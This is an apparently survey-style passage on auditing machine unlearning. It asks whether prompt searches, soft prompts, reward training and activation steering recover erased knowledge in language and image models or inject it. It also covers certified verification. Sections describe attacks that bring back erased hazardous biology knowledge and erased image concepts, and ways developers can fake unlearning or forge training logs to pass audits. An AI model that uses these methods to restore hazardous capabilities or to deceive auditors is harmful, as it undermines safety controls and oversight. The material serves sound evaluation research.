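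One way the search could have supplied the capability is through the target text. The original model wrote a reply to each of the six questions, and the search used the first ten tokens of each reply as the target and the next 25 as further text to match. That gives at most 210 tokens, all about those six questions, so they can hardly contain the answers to the other 1,267.

The original model's activations could more plausibly have supplied the capability. The search penalised the unlearned model for producing different activations from the original model, which knows many of the answers. But it compared the two models only while they processed the six questions, and only in the three layers that RMU had altered. The penalty probably led the search to a prefix that stops RMU from disrupting those layers, which would count as recovery. An auditor could check this by repeating the search with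 a reference model that never learned the hazardous biology. If the new prefix worked just as well, the reference model could not have been the source of the capability.

Answers can also leak when an auditor tries many prefixes and keeps the one that scores best on the full quiz. This leak is small, because choosing among 1,000 prefixes passes on at most ten bits of information.

Shared patterns in the quiz are harder to rule out as an explanation. The estimate of 380 bits assumes that the answers have nothing in common. Under that assumption, reaching a score of 46% would take about 190 bits. But always picking the longest option also scores 46%, and that rule takes only a few bits to specify. A search could discover it from six examples.

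Other quizzes have the same weakness. According to *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja built a decision tree that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, without reading the questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked for such patterns in 28 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions. An attack on an unlearned model raised accuracy on 21 of them. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions and 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. Some answers also follow from the question's wording. For example, one question asks what a flag called "max_len" does, and the answer is that it sets a maximum length.

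An auditor can measure these shortcuts by hiding the questions and showing a model only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) does this with three language models and takes a majority vote. It also has the models guess the hidden question, because a model that works out the question from the options may be using real knowledge of the subject.

Recovery is still the most likely explanation for most of the gain from Łucki and colleagues' prefix. The score is well above 46%, and the same unlearned model reached 64.7% when they cancelled one direction per layer. But the prefix result alone wouldn't be enough to show this.

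### A prefix from a model that had seen the answers

Feng and colleagues also tried to demonstrate injection directly. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology quiz until it overfitted, so that its weights contained the answers. They then tuned a prefix on this copy, using seven of the questions, and gave the prefix to the ordinary model, whose accuracy on the whole quiz rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

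The ordinary model had never undergone unlearning, so the prefix can't have undone it. A 14-point rise on a quiz is therefore not enough to show that a search has undone unlearning. Feng and colleagues go further and conclude that prompt optimisation can inject knowledge of the forget set.

It is less certain that the prefix carried answers from the overfitted copy to the ordinary model. The copy had memorised every answer, but it could influence the prefix only through its behaviour on seven questions. The prefix may instead have given the ordinary model a quiz pattern to follow, or helped that model, which is very small, to express information it already had as a letter from A to D. Repeating the search with a copy overfitted to a scrambled answer key would separate these explanations. If the prefix carried answers, the ordinary model would start giving the scrambled ones.

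### Rewards that depend on the answer

Reinforcement learning can leak answers to a model through the reward, even when the model never sees them. LUNAR is an unlearning method that retrains one weight matrix so that the model responds to questions about the forget set with replies such as "I don't know". A 2026 attack on a Llama-2-7B model treated with LUNAR sampled several replies to each question, scored them by how many words they shared with the true answer, and trained the model to make the high-scoring replies more likely.

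Before this training, the model answered about 5% of the questions on a single try and about 30% within 16 tries. After five passes of training, it answered 60% on a single try. The model could already produce the answers it had found within 16 tries. The other answers may have been rare replies that those tries had missed, or the model may have pieced them together from the scores, as a player finds a hidden object by hearing "warmer" and "colder".

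Much of the knowledge was probably still there, because a separate attack on the same model recovered 45% by shifting its activations, without using any answers. To find out how much the reward contributed, an auditor can leave some questions out of the training and test the model on them.

### Searches that don't use the answer

Some searches avoid the problem by not using the answer. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovers knowledge by finding the words in the question that the original model relied on when it answered correctly, then emphasising them in the prompt to the unlearned model. The original model influences the choice of words, but the method adds no facts to the prompt.

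Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, attacked the Harry Potter model with prompts that they tuned to force an affirmative reply, without using any information about the true answer. They also attacked the original model, which Schwinn and colleagues did not do. The attack drew out 57% of the answers from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. A model that had never read the books would probably guess some answers correctly, but the small drop suggests that unlearning removed little.

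### Prompts shorter than the text they produce

The same paper proposes a test that is safe to use with a known answer. If a prompt is much shorter than the text it makes a model produce, the prompt can't have spelled out the text, so the model must have contributed part of it. Schwarzschild and colleagues define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y as

ACR = length of y / length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce y exactly

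with both lengths in tokens, and count a text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. To look for the shortest prompt, they run GCG on five random tokens. If it succeeds, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the one they find.

They tried the test on 100 strings of random tokens and never found a prompt shorter than its target. Simple counting explains why. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one random string in 50,000 could have a shorter prompt. (Soft prompts have no such limit, which is why Chen and colleagues could force 150 random characters with one vector.)

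Their other control is more informative, because real sentences are much easier to predict than random tokens. They took sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training and again found no prompt shorter than its target. By contrast, one of the models, Pythia-1.4B, had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations.

On TOFU, the test detected knowledge that ordinary questions missed. Schwarzschild and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget some of the dataset's fictional authors. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but for a considerable share of them, the search still found a prompt shorter than the answer that made the model produce it.

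The test gives a prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" a very high ratio even though the model has memorised nothing in particular. It also requires the exact text, so it measures recitation and can't detect a skill. Feng and colleagues recommend it as a strict standard, under which a positive result strongly suggests the information is present and a negative one is inconclusive.

Their results show why it still needs a control. They measured the ratio for answers to WMDP questions in four versions of Zephyr: the original, one treated with RMU on both subjects, and two treated with negative preference optimisation (NPO), each on one subject. The table gives the median ratios.

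| Questions | Original | RMU | NPO, biology | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 2.75 |

On the cybersecurity questions, the ratio fell further in the model that had unlearned biology than in the one that had unlearned cybersecurity, so part of the fall probably reflects general damage to the model. The ratios above 1 are also hard to interpret, because the search added its tokens to a question, and the question itself can help the model produce the answer. Running the same test on a model that never learned the subject would show how much the question helps.

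### Letters, options and free answers

The way an auditor scores the answers can change the result substantially. With Łucki and colleagues' prefix, the unlearned Zephyr model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the answer letter with the highest probability, but 26.3% when the model generated its answer freely. The scoring method also mattered after fine-tuning. Scores based on letters returned towards the original level, but scores based on the text of each option recovered less, particularly after negative preference optimisation.

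A model that has to write its own answer gets no help from seeing the options, but it can fail to write an answer that it would recognise. RMU makes models produce gibberish on hazardous topics, and Łucki and colleagues found that the prefixes with the best quiz scores didn't always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. The 26.3% therefore doesn't prove that the prefix supplied the answers.

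Many quiz questions make no sense without their answer options. *Deep Ignorance* used OpenAI's o3 model to pick out the biology questions that make sense without them. An auditor who uses such a subset has to test the original model on it too, because its questions may be easier or harder than those in the full quiz.

Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these results. The first, "minimal information injection", is that a test should not let new information into the model. The second, "downstream task awareness", is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model. They suggest that auditors disclose an injection budget and report results for several answer formats side by side.

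A budget in bits is only a partial answer, because a few bits can convey a useful quiz pattern and a prefix with room for thousands may contain no answers. Auditors should also list everything the search consulted. For fine-tuning, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, the number of bits of task-relevant information that training stores in the weights. It uses toy models to work out when this measure indicates that training drew out a latent capability and when it indicates that training taught a new one.

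### Adding a concept's direction to an image model

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026) introduces SAE-Audit, a method with some of the most careful controls in this area, but the results still don't rule out injection. SAE-Audit uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

To test whether an image generator has lost the concept of a cat, the researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the animal, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They look for features that respond to the cat in the original model but respond much less after erasure, and select ten at each of three places in the network. They take the average size of the original model's response on these features, turn it into a fixed direction, and add that direction to the unlearned model's activations while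 it generates an image. They test on scenes they didn't use to find the direction.

They ran this on 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method. A detector then counted how often the concept reappeared.

| What they added to the unlearned model | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Random features, same strength | 2% |
| Direction for a different concept, same strength | 4% |
| Direction for the erased concept | 40% |

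These averages come from one of two rules for choosing where to intervene. Under the other rule, the method's rate was 21%. The researchers call these results exploratory because they had already seen some of the test scenes when they made certain design choices. They later settled the design and ran a new test on cats. The cat direction produced a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, and a random direction produced none. The original model produced a cat in only 21. Because detectors can mistake a patch of fur for a cat, three people also judged a sample of the pictures. They found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures made with the cat direction and 1 of 20 made with a random one.

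The random control shows that disturbing the model by the same amount is not enough to bring back the concept. The control with a different concept shows that the direction has to match the concept being recovered. But the cat direction comes from the original model, so neither control can show whether the unlearned model retains the concept of a cat or is drawing a cat from information supplied by that direction.

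Two further results show how much the outcome depends on that information. When the researchers set the selected features to zero in the unlearned model and added nothing, no cats appeared. When they added the cat direction to prompts that asked for a dog, cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 when they added a random direction. They accept that the model may be building the concept from what they supplied.

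The way the erasure methods work makes it more likely, in many cases, that the search recovered the capability than that it supplied it. Five of the six methods change only the parts of the network that connect the prompt to the picture, so most of the weights that do the drawing are intact. A proper test would be to add the same direction to a model trained without pictures of cats.

### Facts and models that never had the answer

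*UNO* (2025) included such a comparison for fine-tuning. It gave unlearned image generators and a retrained reference the same 50 training updates and compared how often each produced the forgotten class. On celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained the forgotten attribute more readily than the reference did, which suggests these models had kept some of it. Results on other image collections differed sharply.

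If retraining is too expensive, an auditor can use facts that the model never learned. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models some invented facts and made them forget a few. They then compared the forgotten facts with similar ones that the models had never seen, using new wordings for both. For each fact, they calculated

Δ = loss in the unlearned model − loss in the model before it learned any of the facts

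The model has retained some information about the forgotten facts if Δ tends to be lower for them than for facts it never learned. This test flagged the model that still contained the facts in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, and it cleared the retrained reference in 44.

Such a test needs enough control facts to produce a small p-value. With four forgotten facts and four controls, there are only 70 ways to place the forgotten facts among the controls in a ranking, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. That was too large for Yang and Yeung to reject any model after correcting for the 16 or 20 candidates they compared. With 16 controls there are 4,845 ways, which was enough. Controls are easy to add because nobody has to train the model on them.

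An auditor can use the same facts to check a prompt search. If a soft prompt improves answers about never-learned facts as much as answers about forgotten ones, it has probably made the model better at guessing or more fluent. Small differences are weak evidence, since Yang and Yeung found that even two retrained references can differ noticeably on the same fact.

Each of these controls excludes a different false hit, so an audit usually needs several.

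| Control | False hit it excludes | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control: run the same search on a model that never learned the target | The search would produce the answer in any similar model, by teaching it or by improving its guesses | The control may be less capable than the audited model, or know part of the subject |
| Unseen facts: tune or train on some facts and test on unrelated ones | The search stored the answers that the auditor gave it | Quiz patterns, or answers that leak in through a reference model |
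| Random targets: try to force text that can't be in the weights | The search is strong enough to force any text | Real text is easier to predict than random text |
| Answer-free objective: keep the answer out of the target, the reward and any reference model | The search copied the answer from its own objective | Lucky guesses over many tries |
| Free-form answers: remove the options | The model picked the right option through a quiz pattern | The question may give the answer away, and a model that can't write fluently may fail despite knowing it |

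## How much of the input space a search can cover

An auditor who tries a billion of the roughly 10^90 possible twenty-token prompts covers only one in 10^81. Soft prompts are no easier to search exhaustively, because ten vectors for Llama-2-7B contain 40,960 numbers, and a grid with only two values for each would have about 10^12,330 points.

A search can still be informative. Coverage is the share of relevant inputs that a search lets the auditor draw a conclusion about, and it depends on how the auditor measures it.

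### Four measures of coverage

| Measure | What the auditor counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | The share of a region of embedding space | Real prompts take up no volume |
| Expected use | The share of prompts that users are likely to send | Attackers send unlikely prompts |
| Topics | The share of a list of subjects or behaviours | Someone has to write the list, and people can ask about one subject in countless ways |
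| Routes | The share of the ways in which the target information could affect the output | Nobody knows all the routes |

These measures can give very different results. A million prompts from a company's logs might represent nearly everything its customers ask, yet include nothing like the prompt a determined attacker would build. Expected use is a reasonable measure for faults that users might run into by accident, but a poor one for hazardous knowledge, because the people of most concern are looking for unusual prompts that still elicit it.

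Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, propose counting routes through a diagram of which features cause which others. They change the feature the model should have forgotten, along with everything that depends on it, and check whether the output changes. In one test, they retrained a heart-disease model without data on smoking. Smoking no longer appeared to matter on two standard measures of feature importance, but it still affected the predictions through blood pressure and body mass index. In a model of drug use, education looked unimportant because it lowered the predicted risk by one route and raised it by another. In a model of income, age had a moderate effect overall but was a dominant factor for people under 40.

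All of these models predict from tables of data, and the method needs at least a rough causal diagram. The models were retrained without the feature in question, so what the tests found would remain even after perfect unlearning of that feature. Routes are therefore a better measure for capabilities than for deletion requests. An auditor of the biology model could list direct questions, translations, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning from harmless chemistry, then report which of these a search had tried. Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge that passing every such test doesn't prove that nothing is left.

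### Why a fixed set of tests can't certify removal

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that this limit applies to any fixed set of tests over a continuous region. The paper studies small networks in which a skill is present wherever a certain output is above zero. An edit has removed the skill from a region if that output is zero or lower at every point in the region.

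Their proof builds a network that passes any given set of tests but keeps the skill. However many tests there are, the values they use for the network's first input, x, leave gaps. Choose a gap and call its centre c. Then choose a width w small enough that no test falls between c − w and c + w. Three neurons can produce a spike inside this gap:

tent(x) = β × [r(x − c + w) − 2 r(x − c) + r(x − c − w)]

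Here r(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and β sets how steep the spike is. The function is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w and stays there.

The original network has a main pathway for the skill as well as the tent. The edit deletes the main pathway, which leaves

output = tent(x) − βw / 2

The tent is zero at every tested point, so the output is negative there and the skill appears to be gone. But the output is positive wherever x is within w/2 of c, and the builder can make this region as small as they like. A second skill that the edit was meant to preserve still works everywhere.

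Uddin and colleagues built such a network with two inputs and tested it on a 201 by 201 grid of 40,401 points. Every point passed, as did 300 random inputs. The skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide that lay between grid columns 0.002 apart.

The grid was less thorough than its size suggests, because its 40,401 points have only 201 different values of x. The grid's spacing implies that the region is 0.4 wide, so the band fills 0.15% of it. About 2,000 random points would have had a 95% chance of hitting the band, and 300 would have had a 36% chance.

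Choosing each test based on earlier outputs doesn't help if the tester follows fixed rules. Suppose the tester approves a network that really has lost the skill. The builder can record the inputs the tester tried and add a tent that is zero at all of them. The tester will then try the same inputs on the altered network, get the same outputs and approve it too.

The theorem doesn't cover testers who choose inputs at random, because the builder can't know where to hide the spike. It also doesn't cover white-box analysis, which can find the three neurons directly. Nor does it apply to text prompts of limited length, since a tester could in principle try them all, but 10^90 prompts are too many to try in practice.

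More importantly, the theorem shows that for any given set of tests, some network can wrongly pass, not that an ordinary unlearned model is likely to. Uddin and colleagues have only a little evidence about how likely that is. They trained 80 small networks for each number of inputs from two to five. They found hidden pockets in none of the networks with two or three inputs, and in three of the 160 with four or five. Each of those three had passed tests on a full grid of inputs and 1,000 random ones.

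### Testing at random

If a pocket fills a share p of a region, the chance that m random points include at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^m

For a 95% chance, m has to be about 3/p. A pocket of 1.5 in a million therefore takes about two million points.

That is also how Uddin and colleagues arrived at the figure of 1.5 in a million. They drew two million random points from their trained networks' input regions, hit no pocket, and concluded with 95% confidence that the pockets were smaller than that. The true size could be far smaller, and so could the chance of finding one with another two million points. (Random sampling always gives an upper limit of this kind, never zero.)

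Running two million tests is practical for a small network. With a large language model, the harder problem is deciding what to sample from, because an auditor learns almost nothing from a uniform sample of embedding space.

### Why volume is a poor measure in high dimensions

Suppose a search covers the space of ten soft-prompt vectors, and the capability returns in a box half as wide as the search region in every direction. The box would fill half the region in one dimension, but it fills only about one part in 10^12,330 in 40,960 dimensions, so random sampling would never find it. An optimiser might find it in a few dozen steps by following the gradient. The volume of such a box therefore indicates how often random points would hit it, but not how hard it is for an attacker to find.

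Most of the volume also consists of inputs that nobody cares about. Shrinking a box in this space by 1% in every direction leaves only about one part in 10^179 of its volume, so nearly all uniform samples have at least some numbers close to their extreme values.

Nor can an auditor hope to show that a capability is absent from the whole of embedding space. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers can produce almost any output from some sequence of input vectors, whatever their training. The key is a common design in which each block of the network normalises its input x, applies some function f to the result, and adds x back:

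g(x) = f(normalised x) + x

Normalisation keeps the input to f within fixed limits, so the output of f can't exceed some maximum size M. To get a chosen output y, we need an x that satisfies

x = y − f(normalised x)

The right-hand side is never longer than M plus the length of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one point in that ball fixed, and that point is the required x. The same argument works for a whole sequence and for one block after another.

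Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this with GPT-2 by finding input vectors from which its last layer produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The underlying result is a theorem. Chen and colleagues showed something similar by experiment when they made Llama models output random strings.

The theorem means that "no input vectors can produce this text" is almost always false, even for a model that never saw the text. A claim that no input vectors can bring back a capability therefore needs to specify a region of embedding space, such as a ball around the vectors of real prompts. The theorem doesn't show that the right vectors are easy to find, or that some text prompt can produce any given output. It assumes that every input vector can be chosen freely and that all the outputs are read at once, whereas a chatbot writes one token at a time.

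### Proving a claim about a whole region

Once the region is bounded, white-box access lets an auditor draw conclusions about untested inputs. Suppose a positive output means the skill is present, and the auditor can calculate from the weights that this output rises by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. If one test input gives an output of −m, the skill is absent for every input within a distance of m/K. Verification software uses more refined versions of this idea.

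An exact solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the claim is false. Uddin and colleagues convert every weight to an exact fraction and treat each neuron as two cases, on and off. If the solver rules out a counterexample in every combination of cases, the claim is proved for every point in the region. They then repeat the proof on larger regions to find the certified radius, the greatest distance by which the region can expand before the claim fails.

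The number of cases can double with each neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Bound propagation is faster. It calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example of how precision gets lost. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute

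y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, simple interval arithmetic gives limits of −4 and 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. The CROWN method avoids this error by expressing its limits as linear functions of the original input, although it still has to approximate curved functions.

Bound propagation never certifies a false claim. When it fails to certify that a skill is gone, the auditor doesn't know whether the skill survives or the bounds are too loose to prove its absence.

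### The networks that proofs have reached

Uddin and colleagues used both methods to certify that an edit had removed a skill. The table shows some of their results.

| Network | Numbers that vary | Method | Certified radius for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 neurons | 2 | Exact solver | at least 0.6 |
| Three inputs, two hidden layers | 3 | Exact solver | at least 0.5 |
| Simplified transformer, six tokens of 8 numbers | 48 | Exact solver | 0.0156 |
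| Standard two-layer transformer, 64 numbers per token | 448 | CROWN | 0.0091 |

For the simplified transformer, the proof covers every possible sequence of six tokens and a small ball of noise around each, so it settles whether any text prompt of that length can still elicit the capability. But with 12 numbers per token instead of 8, the solver ran out of time after five minutes.

For the standard transformer, the proof holds up to a radius of 0.0091, and an attack brought the skill back at 0.03. Nobody knows whether an attack can recover the skill between those two radii. Swapping a single token moves its embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so the proof covers only tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and not the replacement of even one token. It also varies only 448 numbers, while a single soft-prompt vector for Llama-2-7B has 4,096.

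Even a complete proof of this kind covers only the network's output, so the network may still retain the skill. Uddin and colleagues show this by running two copies of an edited network on inputs that differ only in the feature the skill depends on, then calculating how far apart the skill's outputs can be. In one small network, the edit provably kept the output below zero throughout the region. But changing the feature could still move the output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit, so the edit had only suppressed the skill.

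Researchers have proved simpler properties of larger models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether a small disturbance to the input of two sizes of GPT-2 could change which token an attention head weights most heavily. An attention head is a component that decides how much each token matters to another.

| Model and layer | Certified stable | No change found by attack |
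|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The gap between the columns grows with the model's depth and size. Each test on GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also certified, for 20 of 50 inputs, that GPT-2 small's next token would stay the same under disturbances that were again only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates part of its error from samples and adds a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues call the results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample, but the results are weaker than a full proof because an estimate from samples can be too low.

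*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when the vectors can vary freely within boxes, even with only two tokens. But an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case over a fixed list of token substitutions. Token substitutions are closer to what an auditor of text prompts needs to check, but the algorithm covers only one head, and GPT-2 small has 144. Ataei's approximate certificates for GPT-2 heads were typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's.

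Memory is another constraint. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two processors and nearly halved the peak memory on each, but this made the bounds much looser for deeper networks. None of this work comes close to certifying removal in a model with seven billion parameters.

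A proof also needs a definition of the skill that a computer can check, and larger computers wouldn't solve that problem. Uddin and colleagues used skills that a formula can define, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by five. Nobody has a comparable formula for "helps someone make a virus more dangerous". An auditor could use a classifier to label harmful answers, but the proof would then be about what the classifier flags, including its mistakes.

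### Three meanings of "certified"

Researchers use "certified" for three different kinds of guarantee.

| What the certificate covers | What it guarantees | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearning process | The process yields nearly the same distribution of models as one that used only the retain set | The retain set alone may be enough to give a model the capability |
| A region of inputs | A defined behaviour is absent at every point in the region | The behaviour may appear outside the region or after further training |
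| A sample of inputs | With a stated confidence, failures are rarer than some limit under the distribution sampled | An attacker may look for the rare failures |

"Certified unlearning" usually means a guarantee about the process. It uses the same ε and δ as approximate unlearning, but the comparison doesn't have to be with ordinary retraining. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the reference to be any suitable algorithm that is given only the retain set. The definition doesn't require passing a particular audit.

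Noisy fine-tuning can provide such a guarantee. At each step, the developer computes a gradient on the retain set, limits its size, shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise. After enough steps, the noise hides most of the difference between starting from the original model and starting from one that never saw the forget set. But the noise also damages the model. A 2026 survey, also titled *SoK*, describes certified unlearning for large deep models as a barrier researchers have yet to overcome.

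Statistical certificates can also fail in practice. Yang and Yeung tried to certify unlearning without a retrained reference model. Their first threshold was so strict that even a properly retrained model usually failed. After they recalibrated it, the test certified a model in about a third of cases and was inconclusive in the rest. In a quarter of cases, it still certified a model when an attack had only suppressed the answers.

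### Checking the procedure instead of the result

A developer who wants to pass an audit can aim directly at whatever the auditor measures. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that developers offer users a statistic as evidence of deletion. For each answer, they average over its tokens

log p(token, original model) − log p(token, unlearned model)

Deletion should make this gap large on the forget set and leave it near zero on the retain set. If an unlearning method doesn't produce a clear enough difference, they train the model further until it does. They aim for a gap of 6, which makes each token of a forgotten answer about 400 times less likely on average.

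However, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts the reply. The system compares the two models' probabilities for the draft and rejects it if the gap is too large. So a system can score almost perfectly on the statistic while still running the original model, with everything it learned. The statistic shows that the two models differ on the forget set, but it isn't evidence that the developer has deleted anything.

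In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked unlearning in ways designed to pass output tests. They altered only the last layer of an image classifier, or added a gate that detected the forgotten images and returned predictions borrowed from other images. About 97% of these fakes passed existing tests. Zhou and colleagues detected more than 99% of the fakes by comparing the original and unlearned models' activations on forgotten and retained images.

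This is a better test if the developer reports the activations honestly. But a large change in activations doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. RMU, which works by changing activations, might well pass even though it left most of the Zephyr model's biology knowledge in place.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a developer can't prove unlearning even from a model's weights, because different data can produce the same weights. Each training step adjusts the model using the average gradient of a small batch of examples. A developer who finds another batch with almost the same average can list it in the training log in place of the batch that contained the disputed record. The log then appears to show that the model was never trained on that record, although the model is unchanged. Thudi and colleagues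 conclude that a developer can only prove which procedure they carried out, and that outsiders have to be able to check it.

Later work disputes how easy such forgery is. An auditor can repeat each step in the log and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that existing forgeries produced errors often several orders of magnitude larger than these rounding differences, so an auditor would notice them.

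In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, the data points that could replace a given record take up a tiny volume. They infer that forged data would have to be unusual enough to detect. But a forger doesn't pick data at random, so a small volume doesn't make suitable data hard to find. The same is true of soft prompts. The measured errors are stronger evidence against forgery, though they apply only to existing attacks.

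Thudi and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs that a computation was carried out correctly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out that even with such proofs, a developer can correctly run the training on forged data, and it proposes a system designed to resist this. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor check claims about a language model without seeing its weights or training data, but its proofs cover one saved version of the model, not how the developer trained it.

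Thudi and colleagues' main point still holds for deletion requests, because someone who has only the finished model can't tell whether the developer used a person's data. Proof of the procedure is much less useful to the official with the biology model. Even if a developer proved that they had run RMU exactly as its inventors describe, ten harmless texts would still bring the knowledge back.

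## Whether different searches find different failures

An auditor whose search has found nothing can run it again from another starting point, try another algorithm, or try another kind of input, such as an image instead of a text prompt. Each option takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if it finds failures that the earlier search missed.

Suppose search A finds 60 of 100 failures and search B finds 50. Together they find 60 if A finds everything that B does, 80 if their successes are independent, and 100 if they overlap as little as possible. So an auditor who has already run A can't judge from B's success rate alone whether B is worth running.

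### Many starting points

Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied starting points for searches on image generators. Their algorithm, RECORD, looks for 64 real tokens that make the unlearned model behave as the original does when someone names the erased concept. It starts from random tokens and goes through the positions 20 times, in random order. At each position, it uses gradients to pick 64 promising replacements and tests them on a noisy picture of the concept. It keeps the best one only if it also does better than the current token on a fixed set of reference pictures.

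One experiment compared RECORD with two older attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, on 30 combinations of a concept and an erasure method. Each attack produced 50 prompts, and each prompt produced ten pictures. For six of the combinations, the table gives the share of pictures that showed the erased concept.

| Concept and erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
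| Van Gogh, ESD | 3.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% |
| Van Gogh, UCE | 52.8% | 67.2% | 42.8% | 97.6% |
| Church, SPM | 84.6% | 51.6% | 22.8% | 92.2% |
| Garbage truck, Scissorhands | 9.2% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Nudity, EraseDiff | 7.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Beerens and colleagues write that RECORD beats the previous best by a factor of ten. That is about right for the first two rows but not in general. RECORD lost to an older attack in three of the 30 combinations, and in three it did worse than no attack at all. Both older attacks did worse than no attack in nine. An optimiser can easily wander away from an input that already works, so an audit should always include the plain prompt. (The rates are also averages over 50 prompts. A worst-case audit would look at the best of the 50.)

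The researchers then searched the continuous space of prompt embeddings. Some runs began at the target prompt padded with random characters, and others began at random strings. In every region they sampled, they found an embedding that brought the concept back. For Van Gogh's style, the embeddings restored the style in at least 91% of pictures for each of the six erasure methods. One of these methods, AdvUnlearn, changes only the text encoder, so an auditor who supplies an embedding instead of text bypasses the defence and uses the original image network.

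This result is less informative about starting points than it looks. The plot includes only successful runs, so it doesn't show how often a start failed. The original model also gave much the same pattern. As with Concept Inversion, a model that never saw Van Gogh's work might also have working embeddings near every start.

If most starting points lead to success, one or two runs are enough, but an auditor needs more when success is rare. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A single failed run can therefore be bad luck, as it was in some of Chen and colleagues' searches for random strings. More restarts won't help, however, if the algorithm can't reach the failure from any starting point.

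### Searching again after a repair

Restarted searches may also keep finding the same failure. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, dealt with this by repairing the model after each failure they found and then searching again.

In one experiment, researchers started with the original Stable Diffusion and learned a new word for a concept, as in Concept Inversion. They saved the word's vector at many points late in the run, and all the saved vectors could produce the concept. When they made the model forget one of these vectors, chosen at random, the others stopped working too. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the others' similarity to the forgotten vector was between 0.6 and 1. A second search, on the updated model, found new vectors that produced the concept again, but their similarity to the first group was only 0.3 to 0.4.

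The experiment suggests a practical way to count failures. Two inputs exploit the same failure if repairing the model against one also stops the other from working. By that standard, all the vectors from the first run exploited one failure, and the second search found another.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle for several rounds. For each later vector x, they calculated how much of it the earlier ones already accounted for:

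c = cosine similarity between x and its projection onto the space spanned by the earlier vectors

The average of c passed 0.6 once there were three earlier vectors. The researchers therefore predicted that erasing three vectors together would remove the concept, and they tested this with STEREO, a method that collects such vectors and erases them all at once. The learned-word attack succeeded 85.32% of the time after STEREO erased two vectors and 3.21% of the time after it erased three. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 1.52% of the time after three were erased.

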